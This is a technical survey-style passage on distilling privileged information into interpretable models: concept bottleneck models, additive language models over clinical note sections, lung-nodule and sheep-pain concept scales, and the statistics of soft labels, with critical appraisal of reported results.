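| Privileged information | Teacher (%) | Student alone (%) | Distilled student (%) | Recovered share |
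|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact distance from the class boundary, when labels are noisy | 96 | 88 | 95 | 0.88 |
| Noise-free versions of the features | 90 | 68 | 70 | 0.09 |
| The three features that matter, the same for every example | 98 | 89 | 97 | 0.89 |
| The three features that matter, different for each example | 96 | 55 | 56 | 0.02 |

Distillation worked well where the student's own features contained all the information the task required. In the test with noisy labels, the teacher's probabilities were more reliable than the labels. The probabilities also helped the student in the test with three fixed features, where it had to ignore the other 47 features.

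The gain with noise-free features was not statistically significant, and it could not have been large. The student's inputs were the features with noise of equal variance added. The weighted sum that decides the class therefore has a correlation of 1/√2 with the same sum computed from the noisy features. Two normally distributed quantities with this correlation have the same sign 75% of the time, so no rule using the noisy features can be more than 75% accurate. Of the 22 points between teacher and student, 15 were due to information lost to the noise, so the recovered share could not exceed 7/22, or 0.32.

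When the relevant features changed from example to example, nothing in the student's data indicated which three to use. Lopez-Paz and colleagues compare this setup to drawing a box around the object in each training photograph. When a deep embedding detects cues missing from a checklist, the student is in much the same position as in these two tests.

The other simulations used real data. On handwritten digits, the teacher received the full 28 × 28-pixel images and the student received versions reduced to 7 × 7. Distillation improved the student's accuracy significantly with 300 or 500 training images, but the benefit shrank with more images. On data from a robot arm, the student predicted seven motor torques from 21 measurements, while the teacher predicted each torque from the other six. At a well-chosen temperature, the student's error matched the teacher's.

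On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the teacher saw clean images and the student saw noisy ones. Distillation on the 300 labelled images didn't help. The student improved only when the teacher, still trained on 300 labels, supplied soft labels for all 50,000 training images, and even then some temperatures made the student worse. As in the earlier texture example, the privileged information helped by substituting for missing labels. A hospital with few confirmed diagnoses but thousands of archived scans and completed checklists might benefit in the same way.

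### CBM-Suite

In *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) use a linear probe to teach a concept bottleneck model. Their framework, CBM-Suite, uses a pretrained vision encoder to turn a photograph into an embedding z. A concept encoder turns z into concept scores ĉ, and a linear classifier with weights W predicts the class from those scores.

GPT-3 wrote the concepts for most of the datasets from the class names alone. For ImageNet100, a subset of ImageNet with 100 classes, the list has 4,751 phrases. The target scores came from a vision-language model, which, like CLIP, embeds images and text in a shared space, so nobody labelled the photographs with these phrases. The target c for a phrase is the cosine similarity between the photograph's embedding and the phrase's, standardised using the mean and standard deviation over the training data. The concept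 encoder predicts ĉ and is trained to minimise ‖ĉ − c‖².

The probe also learns from z, and gives class scores t. Training the final classifier then means minimising

α [ ℓ(y, softmax(Wĉ)) + κ‖W‖₁ + (1 − κ)‖W‖² ] + β T² KL( softmax(t/T) ‖ softmax(Wĉ/T) ).

The first term is the ordinary cross-entropy with the true label. The second is the sum of the weights' absolute values, which pushes many weights to zero so that each class depends on fewer concepts. The third is the sum of their squares, which discourages very large weights. The parameter κ sets the balance between the two penalties.

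The last term is the distillation term. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the student's probabilities are from the probe's and is zero when they match. The printed formula omits the softmax here, but the comparison needs probabilities. Dividing both sets of scores by T weakens the term's effect on the weights by a factor of roughly T², so the term is multiplied by T² to compensate. Tapli and colleagues set α = β = 1 and T = 2 on ImageNet100, and doubled β on Places365.

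The main comparison used a ResNet-50 as the vision encoder and SAIL as the vision-language model.

| Accuracy (%) | Concept model, ordinary training | Concept model, distilled | Linear probe | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet100 | 82.27 | 85.47 | 91.30 | 0.35 |
| Places365 | 33.64 | 35.44 | 47.33 | 0.13 |

The concept encoder finishes training before the classifier starts, so the probe affects only the weights in W. The 3.2 points gained on ImageNet100 came from finding better weights for the same concept scores. At least 35% of the original accuracy loss was therefore due to imperfect training of W, not information missing from the scores. It is unknown how the other 5.8 points divide between missing information, the restriction to a weighted sum and remaining flaws in training.

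Some of the gain may not come from the probe. Distillation adds a second data-fitting term to the loss while the penalties on W stay the same size, so the penalties have less relative effect. Training the ordinary version with weaker penalties would be a simple way to test this.

The embedding also hardly counts as privileged information here. The deployed system no longer needs the probe or the vision-language model, but it still computes the embedding of every new photograph and derives the concept scores from it. A student restricted to a hospital checklist would not have the embedding, so these recovered shares may overstate what it could recover.

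### The linearity problem

In many recent concept bottleneck models, one matrix V computes the concept scores from the embedding, and a second matrix W computes the class scores from those. But

W(Vz) = (WV)z,

so the two layers collapse into one matrix applied to the embedding. If V preserves the information in z, a suitable W can reproduce any linear probe, whatever the concepts are called. Tapli and colleagues call this the linearity problem. The hawk and woodpecker example had the same structure: we could name the sum "emperors" and the difference "gsankm", and every class score would stay the same.

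Those names come from two lists that Tapli and colleagues tested, one of random letter strings and the other of words from Wikipedia's page on Roman law. Linear concept models using either list reached over 85% accuracy on ImageNet100. The first list had 2,500 strings, more than the 2,048 numbers in the embedding.

*VLG-CBM* (2024) contains a proof of why this can happen. Let the embedding have d numbers, let w be a probe's weights for one class, and let the model have k concepts, each a random weighted sum of the embedding. The expected squared error of the best linear imitation of the probe is at most

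λ_max (1 − k/d) ‖w‖²

when k is less than d, where λ_max is the embedding's largest variance in any direction. With 2,048 numbers and 1,024 random concepts, the bound is half what it would be with almost none. With 2,048 concepts, the error is zero. Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026), in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, add that even fewer may be enough, because a network's embeddings often occupy only a small part of the space available to them.

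One remedy is to limit each class to a few concepts. *VLG-CBM* compares a random concept layer with a trained one at an average of five non-zero weights per class.

| Accuracy with five concepts per class (%) | Random concepts | Trained concepts |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, CLIP embedding | 67.6 | 88.6 |
| ImageNet, CLIP embedding | 18.0 | 59.7 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 embedding | 41.5 | 73.2 |
| CUB, CLIP embedding | 25.4 | 60.4 |
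| CUB, ResNet-18 embedding | 68.9 | 75.8 |

The limit clearly separates random concepts from trained ones on ImageNet, but not for birds with the ResNet-18, presumably because that network had already learned to separate the species. Five random mixtures of its embedding per species even beat an earlier model with named concepts, which reached 53.5%. Another remedy is to split the decision into a tree with a separate set of concepts at each branching point. A proposition in *Concept Flow Models* (2026) states that a tree with m branching points needs about m times as many random concepts to keep the classes separable.

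### The non-linear layer and its cost

CBM-Suite's concept encoder has a ReLU, the function that sets negative values to zero, between two linear layers:

ĉ = V ReLU(Uz).

The three matrices U, V and W no longer reduce to a single matrix. With this encoder, replacing the relevant concepts with random strings lowered accuracy on ImageNet100 by roughly 25 points, but it had almost no effect on the linear version. Results with random strings also varied more from run to run.

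The non-linear layer makes the model considerably less accurate, as a separate test on ImageNet100 shows.

| Accuracy (%) | Ordinary training | Distilled |
|---|---|---|
| Linear concept encoder | 87.96 | 90.37 |
| Non-linear concept encoder | 82.27 | 85.56 |

Adding the layer lowers accuracy by 5.7 points, and distillation recovers 3.3 of them. The distilled non-linear model is still less accurate than the linear model without distillation.

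Distillation recovers 72% of the gap between the linear model and the probe, about twice the share it recovers for the non-linear model. This is expected, because a linear student can nearly copy the probe through the collapsed matrix. As with joint training on the bird data, the recovered share looks best where the constraint is weakest.

The last two layers are linear, so the class scores are (WV) ReLU(Uz), and the classifier is in effect a linear probe on the concept encoder's hidden layer. Tapli and colleagues' claim that the ReLU forces predictions to pass through the concepts therefore seems too strong, since the ReLU only moves the collapse forward by one layer. The concept list still matters because the hidden layer learned to predict scores for those concepts, and it keeps less class information when the concepts are random strings.

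Even after a drop of 25 points, the model's accuracy is around 60%, compared with 1% for guessing among 100 classes. Much of its accuracy therefore doesn't require meaningful concepts.

Schmalwasser and colleagues show that other non-linear functions may not help either. If a model applies a reversible function such as tanh to the score for each random concept, a sufficiently flexible classifier can undo it and reconstruct the embedding exactly, assuming there are enough concepts and the embeddings lie in a linear subspace. CBM-Suite's final classifier can't do this because it is linear.

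Tapli and colleagues also propose a way to screen a concept list before training. For each photograph, they turn the 100 highest target scores into probabilities p and calculate the entropy, −Σ p log p. Entropy is low when a few concepts dominate and reaches its maximum of 4.61 when all 100 are equal. With SAIL's scores on ImageNet100, the average entropy was 3.66 for the relevant concepts, 4.50 for Roman law and 4.57 for random strings.

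The measure worked much less well with other vision-language models. With CLIP, the relevant and Roman-law lists were nearly tied on ImageNet100 (4.479 and 4.480), and the Roman-law terms scored slightly better on CUB and Places365. Tapli and colleagues warn that each vision-language model needs its own threshold, but changing the threshold would not correct these rankings.

### Choosing the encoder and the vision-language model

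Tapli and colleagues repeated the ImageNet100 test with three newer vision encoders and three other vision-language models. All the concept models below use the same method.

| | ResNet-50 | DINOv2 | Franca | Perception Encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the linear probe (%) | 91.30 | 92.72 | 94.10 | 96.56 |
| Cost with concept scores from CLIP (points) | 2.14 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.72 |
| Cost with SAIL | 5.74 | 3.44 | 5.70 | 3.00 |
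| Cost with FLAIR | 4.30 | 3.04 | 4.02 | 2.72 |
| Cost with SigLIP | 1.18 | 0.98 | 0.42 | 0.42 |

The concept model is only 0.42 points below the probe with either Perception Encoder and SigLIP or Franca and SigLIP. For the ResNet-50, switching from SAIL to SigLIP raised accuracy by 4.6 points, more than distillation did. Changing encoders made an even larger difference on Places365, where the main test's distilled model reached 35.44% and one built on Perception Encoder and CLIP reached 54.64%, well above the old probe. Anyone who wants a more accurate concept model should probably try better encoders before adjusting the distillation.

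The way the target scores are computed, rather than a nearly harmless constraint, may explain why accuracy falls by only 0.42 points. Apart from the standardisation, the scores are a matrix of text embeddings multiplied by the vision-language model's image embedding. That embedding typically has about a thousand numbers or fewer, so 4,751 targets can contain all of its information. A concept encoder that predicted every target perfectly could therefore give the classifier a second deep embedding, relabelled with 4,751 phrases. SigLIP and CLIP may give high accuracy partly because their image embeddings already separate the classes well.

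CBM-Suite was more accurate than two earlier concept models, LaBo and Label-Free CBM, on CUB and CIFAR-100, but LaBo was more accurate on ImageNet, at 83.97% against 81.56%. The figures for the earlier models come from their own papers, and CBM-Suite used the best encoder for each dataset, so better encoders could explain much of its advantage.

### Whether the concepts describe the picture

Many of the strongest concepts for sample classes in the supplement to *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) fit their class, but some do not, although Tapli and colleagues judge them to be well matched. The top five for robin include "a bright orange breast" and "a small songbird". But the top five for cactus wren, a speckled brown bird, include "a large, green head" and "long hind legs for jumping", and one of the strongest concepts for slide rule is "a train schedule".

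Tapli and colleagues warn that researchers still need to test distilled models for leakage. Distillation can't add leakage to CBM-Suite's concept scores, because the scores are fixed before it starts. But it can teach the classifier to exploit leakage already in the scores, since it favors any weights that reproduce the probe's answers. Even without leakage, every score still comes from an opaque network.

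Errors in the targets also cause problems. Schmalwasser and colleagues argue that a vision-language model's random mistakes matter less than its consistent ones, because random mistakes can cancel out over many photographs. If the model always gives "sky" and "clouds" high scores together, the concept encoder will learn to do the same, and its "clouds" score will be wrong for photographs of a clear sky. This can happen without leakage, and high classification accuracy won't reveal it.

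*Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes a version in which the distillation also shapes the concept scores. The student learns to reproduce the similarities that its teacher, CLIP, assigns between images and texts. These similarities replace the class labels, so training needs no labelled images. The student kept most of its accuracy on six datasets but not on DTD, a collection of textures, possibly because CLIP does poorly there and gives uninformative soft labels. Training everything at once makes leakage a greater concern than in CBM-Suite, because the concept scores can change to carry any information that helps the student match CLIP.

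### Sections of a clinical note

Text often comes already divided into parts that a person can name. Karthikeyan K, Thirukovalluru and Carlson (2025), in *Additive Large Language Models for Semi-Structured Text*, use the sections of a hospital admission note, such as "present illness" and "medical history", as the inputs to an additive model called CALM. A language model reads each section separately, and a small output layer for that section turns the result into a contribution ℓᵢ to each class. With M sections, the class scores are

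b + (1/M) Σ ℓᵢ(xᵢ),

where xᵢ is the text of section i and b is a baseline. The structure resembles an explainable boosting machine without pair terms, except that a language model takes the place of each curve.

CALM-Distill adds a teacher, which is the same language model fine-tuned on the whole note at once. The student minimises

(1 − α) × cross-entropy + α T² × KL,

with T = 2. As with some of the tabular models, the teacher sees the same data as the student, so it has no privileged information. Its advantage is that it can combine details from different sections.

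The task was to predict from notes with eight sections which intensive-care patients would die in hospital. Karthikeyan K and colleagues measured the area under the precision–recall curve (AUC-PR), which is high when a model can find most of the deaths with few false alarms. Since 1,020 of the 9,773 test patients died, a random ranking would score about 0.10.

| AUC-PR | CALM | Distilled, α = 0.2 | Distilled, α = 0.4 | Distilled, α = 0.6 | Teacher |
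|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion parameters | 0.448 | 0.454 | 0.445 | 0.450 | 0.457 |
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion | 0.470 | 0.479 | 0.486 | 0.477 | 0.494 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 0.496 | 0.512 | 0.517 | 0.517 | 0.532 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.482 | 0.486 | 0.495 | 0.503 | 0.522 |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion | 0.481 | 0.505 | 0.504 | 0.524 | 0.510 |
| Average | 0.475 | 0.487 | 0.489 | 0.494 | 0.503 |

On these averages, distillation recovered 43%, 51% and 68% of the lost accuracy as α rose. Karthikeyan K and colleagues describe the improvement as consistent, and distillation did improve 14 of the 15 results. The exception was the smallest model at α = 0.4, which scored slightly below plain CALM. One Gemma student also beat its teacher. Both differences are small enough that they could be noise.

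Alternatively, the student can use pairs of sections, which makes its form less restrictive. Karthikeyan K and colleagues tried four settings of this approach on the same five language models. The best raised the average AUC-PR only to 0.480, and two lowered it slightly. Distillation raised it much more without changing the student's form, so a good part of CALM's original deficit seems to have come from how it was trained.

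On a separate set of long discharge notes with only 2,534 training examples, CALM without a teacher scored slightly higher on AUC-PR than the unrestricted model for all four language models tested, though not always on ordinary AUC. This fits the earlier argument that a restriction can improve accuracy when data are scarce.

CALM's contributions are exact, because no other section can affect the number assigned to "medical history". But a reader still can't follow how the language model arrives at that number, so the model doesn't meet a strict transparency constraint. In a version that used question-and-answer pairs instead of sections, "Room air" and "Room air (RA)" received different risk scores despite meaning the same thing. The allergies section was among the most influential in the eight-section version, which is surprising in a model that predicts death. A doctor could see from CALM's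 output that the section mattered, but would have to examine the notes to find out why.

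## Clinical scoring criteria for lung nodules and sheep faces

Radiologists judge a lung nodule, a small growth visible on a CT scan, by named criteria such as how sharp its edge is. Trained observers score a sheep's pain from its ears, eyes and nose. A model for either task can use these existing criteria as its concepts. Experts have also scored collections of training images on these criteria, and their scores can serve as privileged information.

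As in the SVM+ experiments with animal attributes, the privileged information is the readable part. The deployed model is still a deep network.

### The LIDC-IDRI ratings

The Lung Image Database Consortium and Image Database Resource Initiative (LIDC-IDRI) is a public collection of 1,018 chest CT scans from 1,010 patients. According to *An Appraisal of Lung Nodules Automatic Classification Algorithms for CT Images*, four radiologists read each scan independently, then each saw the others' marks and made a final decision, without having to agree. They rated each nodule of at least 3 mm on eight attributes: subtlety (how hard it is to spot), internal structure, calcification, sphericity, margin, lobulation, spiculation (spikes at the edge) and texture. They also rated malignancy from 1 (highly unlikely) to 5 (highly suspicious).

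The malignancy rating is the radiologists' opinion, and *NodMAISI* (2025) describes labels based on it as a proxy that lacks confirmation from tissue samples. A model that predicts the ratings well therefore matches radiologists' judgments, which may be wrong about which nodules are cancer. The same radiologists rated the attributes, so the attributes probably contain much of the information behind the malignancy rating, as with the arthritis signs on knee X-rays.

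### Proto-Caps

Gallée, Beer and Götz (2023), in *Interpretable Medical Image Classification using Prototype Learning and Privileged Information*, used these ratings to train a network called Proto-Caps. For each of the eight attributes, the network turns a small image of the nodule into a vector of 16 numbers. It is trained to predict the radiologists' average rating for each attribute from that attribute's vector, and malignancy from all eight vectors together.

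The network also learns 80 prototypes, two for each possible rating of each attribute. Each prototype is the vector of a real training nodule. For a new nodule, the system finds the nearest prototype for each attribute and displays the training nodule's picture and rating. Gallée, Lisson and colleagues (2024) explain in *Evaluating the Explainability of Attributes and Prototypes for a Medical Classification Model* that the system then computes malignancy from the vectors of those eight prototypes.

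The last step is a single layer of weighted sums, so each prototype always adds the same amounts to the malignancy scores. A doctor could look these amounts up in an 80-row table and add up the eight rows that apply. But two prototypes with the same rating can add different amounts. If one prototype for "spiculation 4" adds 0.9 to "highly suspicious" and another adds 0.2, two nodules with identical displayed ratings can get different answers, which is a form of leakage.

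Proto-Caps could satisfy only the looser form of the transparency constraint, which allows an opaque network to supply the named scores, and its leakage violates even that form. A radiologist can compare the nodule with the prototype pictures but can't recompute which prototype is nearest.

### What 93.0% accuracy means

Gallée and colleagues averaged the radiologists' ratings for each attribute. For malignancy, they fitted a bell curve to the ratings and trained the network to match it. Ratings of 3, 4, 4 and 5 would give a soft label of about 57% on 4, 21% each on 3 and 5, and 1% on 2. They left out nodules that fewer than three radiologists had rated and those with an average malignancy rating of 3.

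The second exclusion removes many of the hardest cases. In a sample of 1,109 LIDC-IDRI nodules described in *Computer-aided detection (CADe) and diagnosis (CADx) system for lung cancer*, 323 (29%) were rated indeterminate.

The accuracy measure is also lenient, because it counts a prediction within one point of the true rating as correct. With nodules rated 3 excluded, a model that only separates ratings below 3 from those above it can score 100% by predicting 2 for the lower group and 4 for the higher one.

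| System | Predicts the attributes | Malignancy accuracy, within one point (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Proto-Caps | yes | 93.0 |
| X-Caps, an earlier capsule network | yes | 86.4 |
| TumorNet | no | 92.3 |
| 3D-CNN+MTL | no | 90.0 |
| CapsNet | no | 77.0 |

Proto-Caps was 6.6 points more accurate than X-Caps, the explainable baseline, and 0.7 points more accurate than the best unexplained network, so the reported figures show no accuracy cost. But Gallée and colleagues took the other models' figures from earlier publications and reported the best of three runs for their own model, whose accuracy had a standard deviation of 1.5 points across five test folds. *The Pitfalls of Sample Selection* (2021) also warns that which LIDC-IDRI nodules are included can severely affect results.

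Comparisons within the study are more reliable. The same network reached 92.4% without attribute ratings, so the ratings made it easier to interpret without clearly changing its accuracy. A version with the ratings but no prototypes reached 93.7%. On this evidence, deciding through prototypes lowers accuracy by less than one percentage point, if at all.

### Later results on the same scans

The same group's next model, HierViT, uses a vision transformer, a newer kind of image network. *Hierarchical Vision Transformer with Prototypes for Interpretable Medical Image Classification* (Gallée, Beer and Götz, 2025) reports 94.8% for HierViT and 91.6% for a joint concept bottleneck model with the same eight attributes. HierViT passes a whole vector for each attribute to the final decision, so some of its advantage may come from information the ratings don't cover.

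The published 95% interval for HierViT, 94.5% to 95.1%, is too narrow because it treats 27,379 image samples as independent, although many show the same nodule in different slices or with different radiologists' outlines. The standard deviation of 1.4 points across folds is a better guide to the uncertainty. HierViT's listed exclusions don't include nodules rated 3. If those nodules stayed in, they made the test easier, because a predicted rating of 2, 3 or 4 counts as correct for them.

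In *Minimum Data, Maximum Impact*, Gallée, Lisson and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of scarce attribute ratings. They kept all the malignancy labels but the attribute ratings for only 20 images.

| Model | Images with attribute ratings | Attribute accuracy (%) | Malignancy accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept bottleneck | 19,713 | about 94 | 91.6 |
| Concept bottleneck | 20 | 19.1 | 91.4 |
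| HierViT | 19,713 | 95.0 | 94.8 |
| HierViT | 20 | 80.1 | 90.9 |

With 20 rated images, the bottleneck's attribute scores were wrong four times out of five, even when scores within one point counted as correct, yet its malignancy accuracy hardly changed. The eight scores had come to encode malignancy instead of the attributes they were meant to measure.

*FunnyNodules* (Gallée, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models also learn the right rule connecting attributes to the answer, using artificial nodules whose class follows a known formula. In one test, an oval shape raised the malignancy score of nodules without internal structure but lowered it for nodules with internal structure. The tested models, which included Proto-Caps, HierViT and a concept bottleneck, learned that an oval shape could raise the score but not that it could lower it. Several of them were nearly perfect on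 the ordinary test images.

### Predicting cancer from the same attributes

Tushar, Adamo and Rubin (2026), in *Distilling CT Foundation Models into Editable Concept Bottlenecks*, applied a stricter design to two lung-screening collections that have their own malignancy labels. They trained linear models on LIDC-IDRI to predict the eight attributes from the embeddings of two pretrained CT networks, then gave an additive classifier only those predictions and the nodule's size.

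| AUC on the external collection | First CT network | Second CT network |
|---|---|---|
| Eight predicted attributes and size | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Linear probe on the embedding, without size | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| Size alone | 0.73 | 0.73 |

The readable model did better than the probes, but the probes didn't receive the nodule's size, and size alone did as well as the readable model. So far, then, the predicted attributes add an explanation but no improvement over size alone. How much accuracy the readable model would lose compared with a probe that also received the size is unknown.

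One reason is that the attribute predictions were poor. On nodules held out from training, the better network's predictions explained 24% of the variation in subtlety, 17% in spiculation, and almost none in calcification or sphericity. HierViT's accuracy for spiculation was about 91%, but that counts predictions within one point of the rating as correct, and a model can score well this way if most nodules have similar ratings. Narayanan (2026), in *Evaluating Multi-Task Morphological Concept Learning for Pulmonary Nodule Malignancy Assessment*, found the spiculation and lobulation ratings strongly unbalanced. Learning them alongside malignancy didn't clearly help either (an AUC of 0.558 against 0.552), though that network was tiny and hardly better than guessing.

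### A pain scale for sheep

Noor and Gutiérrez Gaitán (2026), in *When Do Language-Grounded Explanations Help?*, measured the accuracy lost to interpretability in a more even comparison, using the same folds, image encoder and training budget for every model. They used 484 photographs of sheep, of which 334 showed no pain, 126 moderate pain and 24 severe pain.

The concepts come from the Sheep Pain Facial Expression Scale. Ears can be flat, rotated or flipped, eyes can be open or partly closed, and the nose can be shaped like a shallow U, a shallow V or an extended V. The bottleneck compares the embedding of each eye, ear or nose with CLIP's embeddings of phrases describing these states, and turns the similarities into probabilities. For each state, it keeps the highest probability anywhere on the face, so one rotated ear still counts when the other is normal. A linear classifier then predicts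 the pain level from those eight scores alone.

Noor and Gutiérrez Gaitán report Cohen's kappa, which corrects accuracy for agreement by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ).

Here pₒ is the share of correct answers and pₑ is the share expected by chance, given how often the model and the labels use each class. A model that always answers "no pain" is right 69% of the time on these photographs but has a kappa of 0. The bottleneck was right 80.4% of the time and had a kappa of 0.52. This implies a chance level of about 59%, so the bottleneck achieved roughly 21 of the 41 percentage points available above chance.

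| Model | Kappa | Standard deviation across five folds | Accuracy (%) | Facial states correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder with no explanation | 0.609 | 0.046 | 83.1 | |
| Residual attention | 0.578 | 0.084 | 81.4 | |
| Residual attention, regions kept separate | 0.628 | 0.070 | 83.9 | |
| Bottleneck | 0.524 | 0.077 | 80.4 | 80.1 |
| Bottleneck, regions kept separate | 0.446 | 0.091 | 77.7 | 91.1 |
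| Bottleneck, trained without state labels | 0.528 | 0.104 | 79.1 | 10.9 |

The bottleneck's kappa is 0.085 below the plain encoder's and 0.104 below the best model's. These gaps are not much larger than the variation between folds, so the bottleneck probably does lower kappa, but the size of the drop is uncertain.

The residual-attention model loses less accuracy, but the attention it displays does not explain its predictions. The model adds information from the scale's phrases to each region's embedding and shows how much attention each phrase received. Removing a phrase changed the score of the predicted class by only about 0.0001, because the classifier could use the embedding directly and had learned not to use the phrases.

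The main bottleneck mixes the embeddings of different regions before scoring them, so an "eye" score can depend on the ears. Keeping the regions separate makes each score depend only on the part it names, but increases the accuracy loss relative to the plain encoder to 0.163. Noor and Gutiérrez Gaitán say that mixing makes the scores less accurate, but three rounds of mixing gave 91.3% correct states, so their account must be incomplete.

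This loss of accuracy comes entirely from how the network learned to recognise and combine the states, so better training or more photographs could in principle remove it. The scale itself has no gaps. Every state has a pain level of 0, 1 or 2, and a photograph's label is the highest level among its visible regions. Anyone who identified the states correctly would therefore get every label right, and a weighted sum of the eight states is enough to compute them. In the earlier notation, B and F both correspond to a kappa of 1.

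### Rare signs and a misnamed nose

The bottleneck classified 80.1% of the facial states correctly, but this pooled figure is weak evidence of how well it detects pain. Always choosing the most common state for each part would score 86.9%.

| State | Regions | Recognised (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ear flat (no pain) | 762 | 97.5 |
| Ear rotated | 80 | 52.5 |
| Ear flipped | 34 | 32.4 |
| Eye open (no pain) | 629 | 97.5 |
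| Eye partly closed | 104 | 58.7 |
| Nose shallow U (no pain) | 296 | 24.3 |
| Nose shallow V | 35 | 37.1 |
| Nose extended V | 1 | 0 |

The model found 127 of the 254 signs of pain. Noor and Gutiérrez Gaitán stress that it recognised four of the five rare states at 3.5 to 8.3 times their base rates, which shows that it learned something about them. It is still a poor checklist for a vet, who would miss half the signs by relying on it.

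They attribute the low pooled figure to the model giving up a little accuracy on common states to find rare ones. The cause may be simpler, since nearly two thirds of the errors in the table involve the nose. On ears and eyes alone, the model is right 91% of the time, compared with 86% for always naming the most common state.

The nose scores also leak. In 12 test photographs, the model labelled six of 11 noses "extended V", the most severe state, although annotators had marked all six as relaxed. It then used that label as evidence of no pain. Because the collection contained only one true example, the model had learned to apply the label to some other cue common in pain-free sheep.

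As with the nodules, the final accuracy does not reflect such problems. Training without the state labels left kappa at 0.528 but reduced the share of correct states to 10.9%.

### What a clinician could check

A vet using the sheep bottleneck can compare each ear, eye and nose with its stated score and work out the weighted sum by hand. The mistake about the nose is easy to spot, because the explanation lists a severely tense muzzle as a reason to predict no pain, but it is harder to fix. With the average weights, changing the nose from a full "extended V" to the correct "shallow U" lowers the no-pain score by 0.88 and raises the moderate-pain score by 0.76, so an accurate correction could do harm, as it did in the ibis example.

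With Proto-Caps, a radiologist can compare the nodule with a picture for each attribute, which makes a rating such as "spiculation 4" more concrete. The display doesn't show how much each attribute contributed to the malignancy score. Users can also correct HierViT's attributes, and perfect corrections raised its accuracy from 94.8% to 95.6%.

People can miss a model's mistakes even when they are able to check its predictions. In their 2024 study, Gallée and colleagues showed six radiologists 36 nodules with Proto-Caps's predictions. Half of the predictions were chosen to be wrong. Some came with no explanation, some with attribute ratings, and some with both ratings and prototype pictures. The radiologists did best with the full explanation when the model was right, and worst with it when the model was wrong. Their confidence in wrong predictions also tended to rise as the explanations became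 fuller. The study was small and used only single slices of each scan, which the radiologists found unfamiliar. Noor and Gutiérrez Gaitán haven't yet tested their explanations on vets or farm workers.

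## Tests of whether privileged information is what helps

Privileged features can speed up learning, but they can't raise the accuracy of the best rule on the interpretable features x. The best rule outputs the correct probability of each class given x. In *Transfer and Marginalize*, Collier, Jenatton and colleagues (2022) prove that, of all predictions based on x alone, these probabilities are on average the closest to those of a perfect teacher that also uses the privileged features. A student that imitates such a teacher as well as it can therefore learns the same probabilities that ordinary training would reach with enough correctly labelled data.

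If privileged information helps, its benefit should be largest with few training examples and shrink with many, in line with Vapnik's claim that SVM+ learns at a faster rate. But a student can also outperform its ordinarily trained counterpart for other reasons, such as a different loss or more tuning. Such differences might also explain CBM-Suite's gains from distillation.

### How soft labels reduce noise

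In the earlier example, 80% of examples with the named attribute belong to the class. Suppose a learner estimates this proportion from hard labels. Each label is 1 or 0, so its variance is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16.

Now let a teacher that uses both the attribute and the texture supply the exact probability instead. Of the examples with the attribute, 77% also have the texture, and their soft label is 0.76 / 0.77 = 0.987. The other 23% get 0.04 / 0.23 = 0.174. The mean is still 0.8, but the variance is

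0.77 × (0.987 − 0.8)² + 0.23 × (0.174 − 0.8)² ≈ 0.117.

The average of 100 soft labels is therefore about as precise as the average of 137 hard ones. In general, with s for the teacher's probability,

variance of hard labels = variance of s + average of s(1 − s).

The last term is the uncertainty that remains after the teacher has used all its features, and it equals the reduction in variance. It approaches zero as those features come closer to determining the class.

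| Texture matches the class | Soft label with texture | Soft label without texture | Variance | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.941 | 0.500 | 0.042 | 74% |
| 95% | 0.987 | 0.174 | 0.117 | 27% |
| 99% | 0.997 | 0.039 | 0.150 | 6% |
| 100% | 1 | 0 | 0.160 | 0% |

A teacher that is always certain and always right just returns the hard labels. This is a problem for using deep features as privileged information, because the features that discriminate best lead to teacher predictions that add the least to those labels.

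Lower variance also adds little accuracy here. Suppose a learner has seven labelled examples and must choose between following the attribute and reversing it. Its expected accuracy is 78.0% with hard labels and 79.5% with exact soft labels. The recovered share of the gap to the 95% reference is 0.09, out of a possible 0.12. With three examples, soft labels lower expected accuracy from 73.8% to 71.9%. The learner with soft labels chooses the wrong rule whenever the texture contradicts the attribute in at least two of the three examples, and the texture contradicts the attribute slightly more often than the true label does (23% against 20%).

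### What the teacher has to know

All this assumes that the teacher's probabilities are exactly right. A teacher that estimates them from the student's own labelled examples may add nothing. Suppose 20 training examples have the attribute. Of the 15 that also have the texture, 14 belong to the class, as does one of the other five. The teacher's soft labels are 14/15 and 1/5, and their average over the 20 examples is (14 + 1) / 20 = 0.75. The average of the hard labels is also 15 / 20 = 0.75, so the student learns the same thing from either set of labels.

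If the teacher learns from the labelled examples and then supplies soft labels for a very large unlabelled collection, the variance per labelled example falls from 0.16 to about 0.043, which has the same effect as having 3.7 times as many labels. A more discriminative texture cue helps more in this setup, because the teacher's soft labels can nearly replace the missing ones.

The teacher should also receive the named features. If it used only the texture, its soft labels would be 0.95 and 0.05, and they would average 0.743 instead of 0.8 over examples with the attribute. That error is harmless in this example, but with several attributes it could change which rule the student learns. A linear probe on an embedding has the same problem to the extent that the embedding lacks the named features.

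*Toward Understanding Privileged Features Distillation in Learning-to-Rank* (Yang, Sanghavi and colleagues, 2022) compares teachers with different inputs on three collections of search results. Only some of the teachers, and not the student, received the features most strongly correlated with the label. The scores below measure how well the top eight results were ranked, with 1 for a perfect order.

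| Collection | No teacher | Teacher with ordinary features | Teacher with privileged features | Teacher with both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo | 0.517 | 0.522 | 0.557 | 0.566 |
| Istella | 0.402 | 0.402 | 0.380 | 0.417 |
| Web30k | 0.241 | 0.241 | 0.205 | 0.252 |

The teacher with ordinary features is the important control. Distilling from it gained almost nothing here, so most of the improvement in the last column seems to come from the privileged features. The teacher with only privileged features made the student worse on two of the three collections.

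Yang and colleagues also found that the student's performance rose and then fell as a privileged feature became more predictive. They attribute the fall to the high variance of a very confident teacher's predictions, much as in the table of soft labels above.

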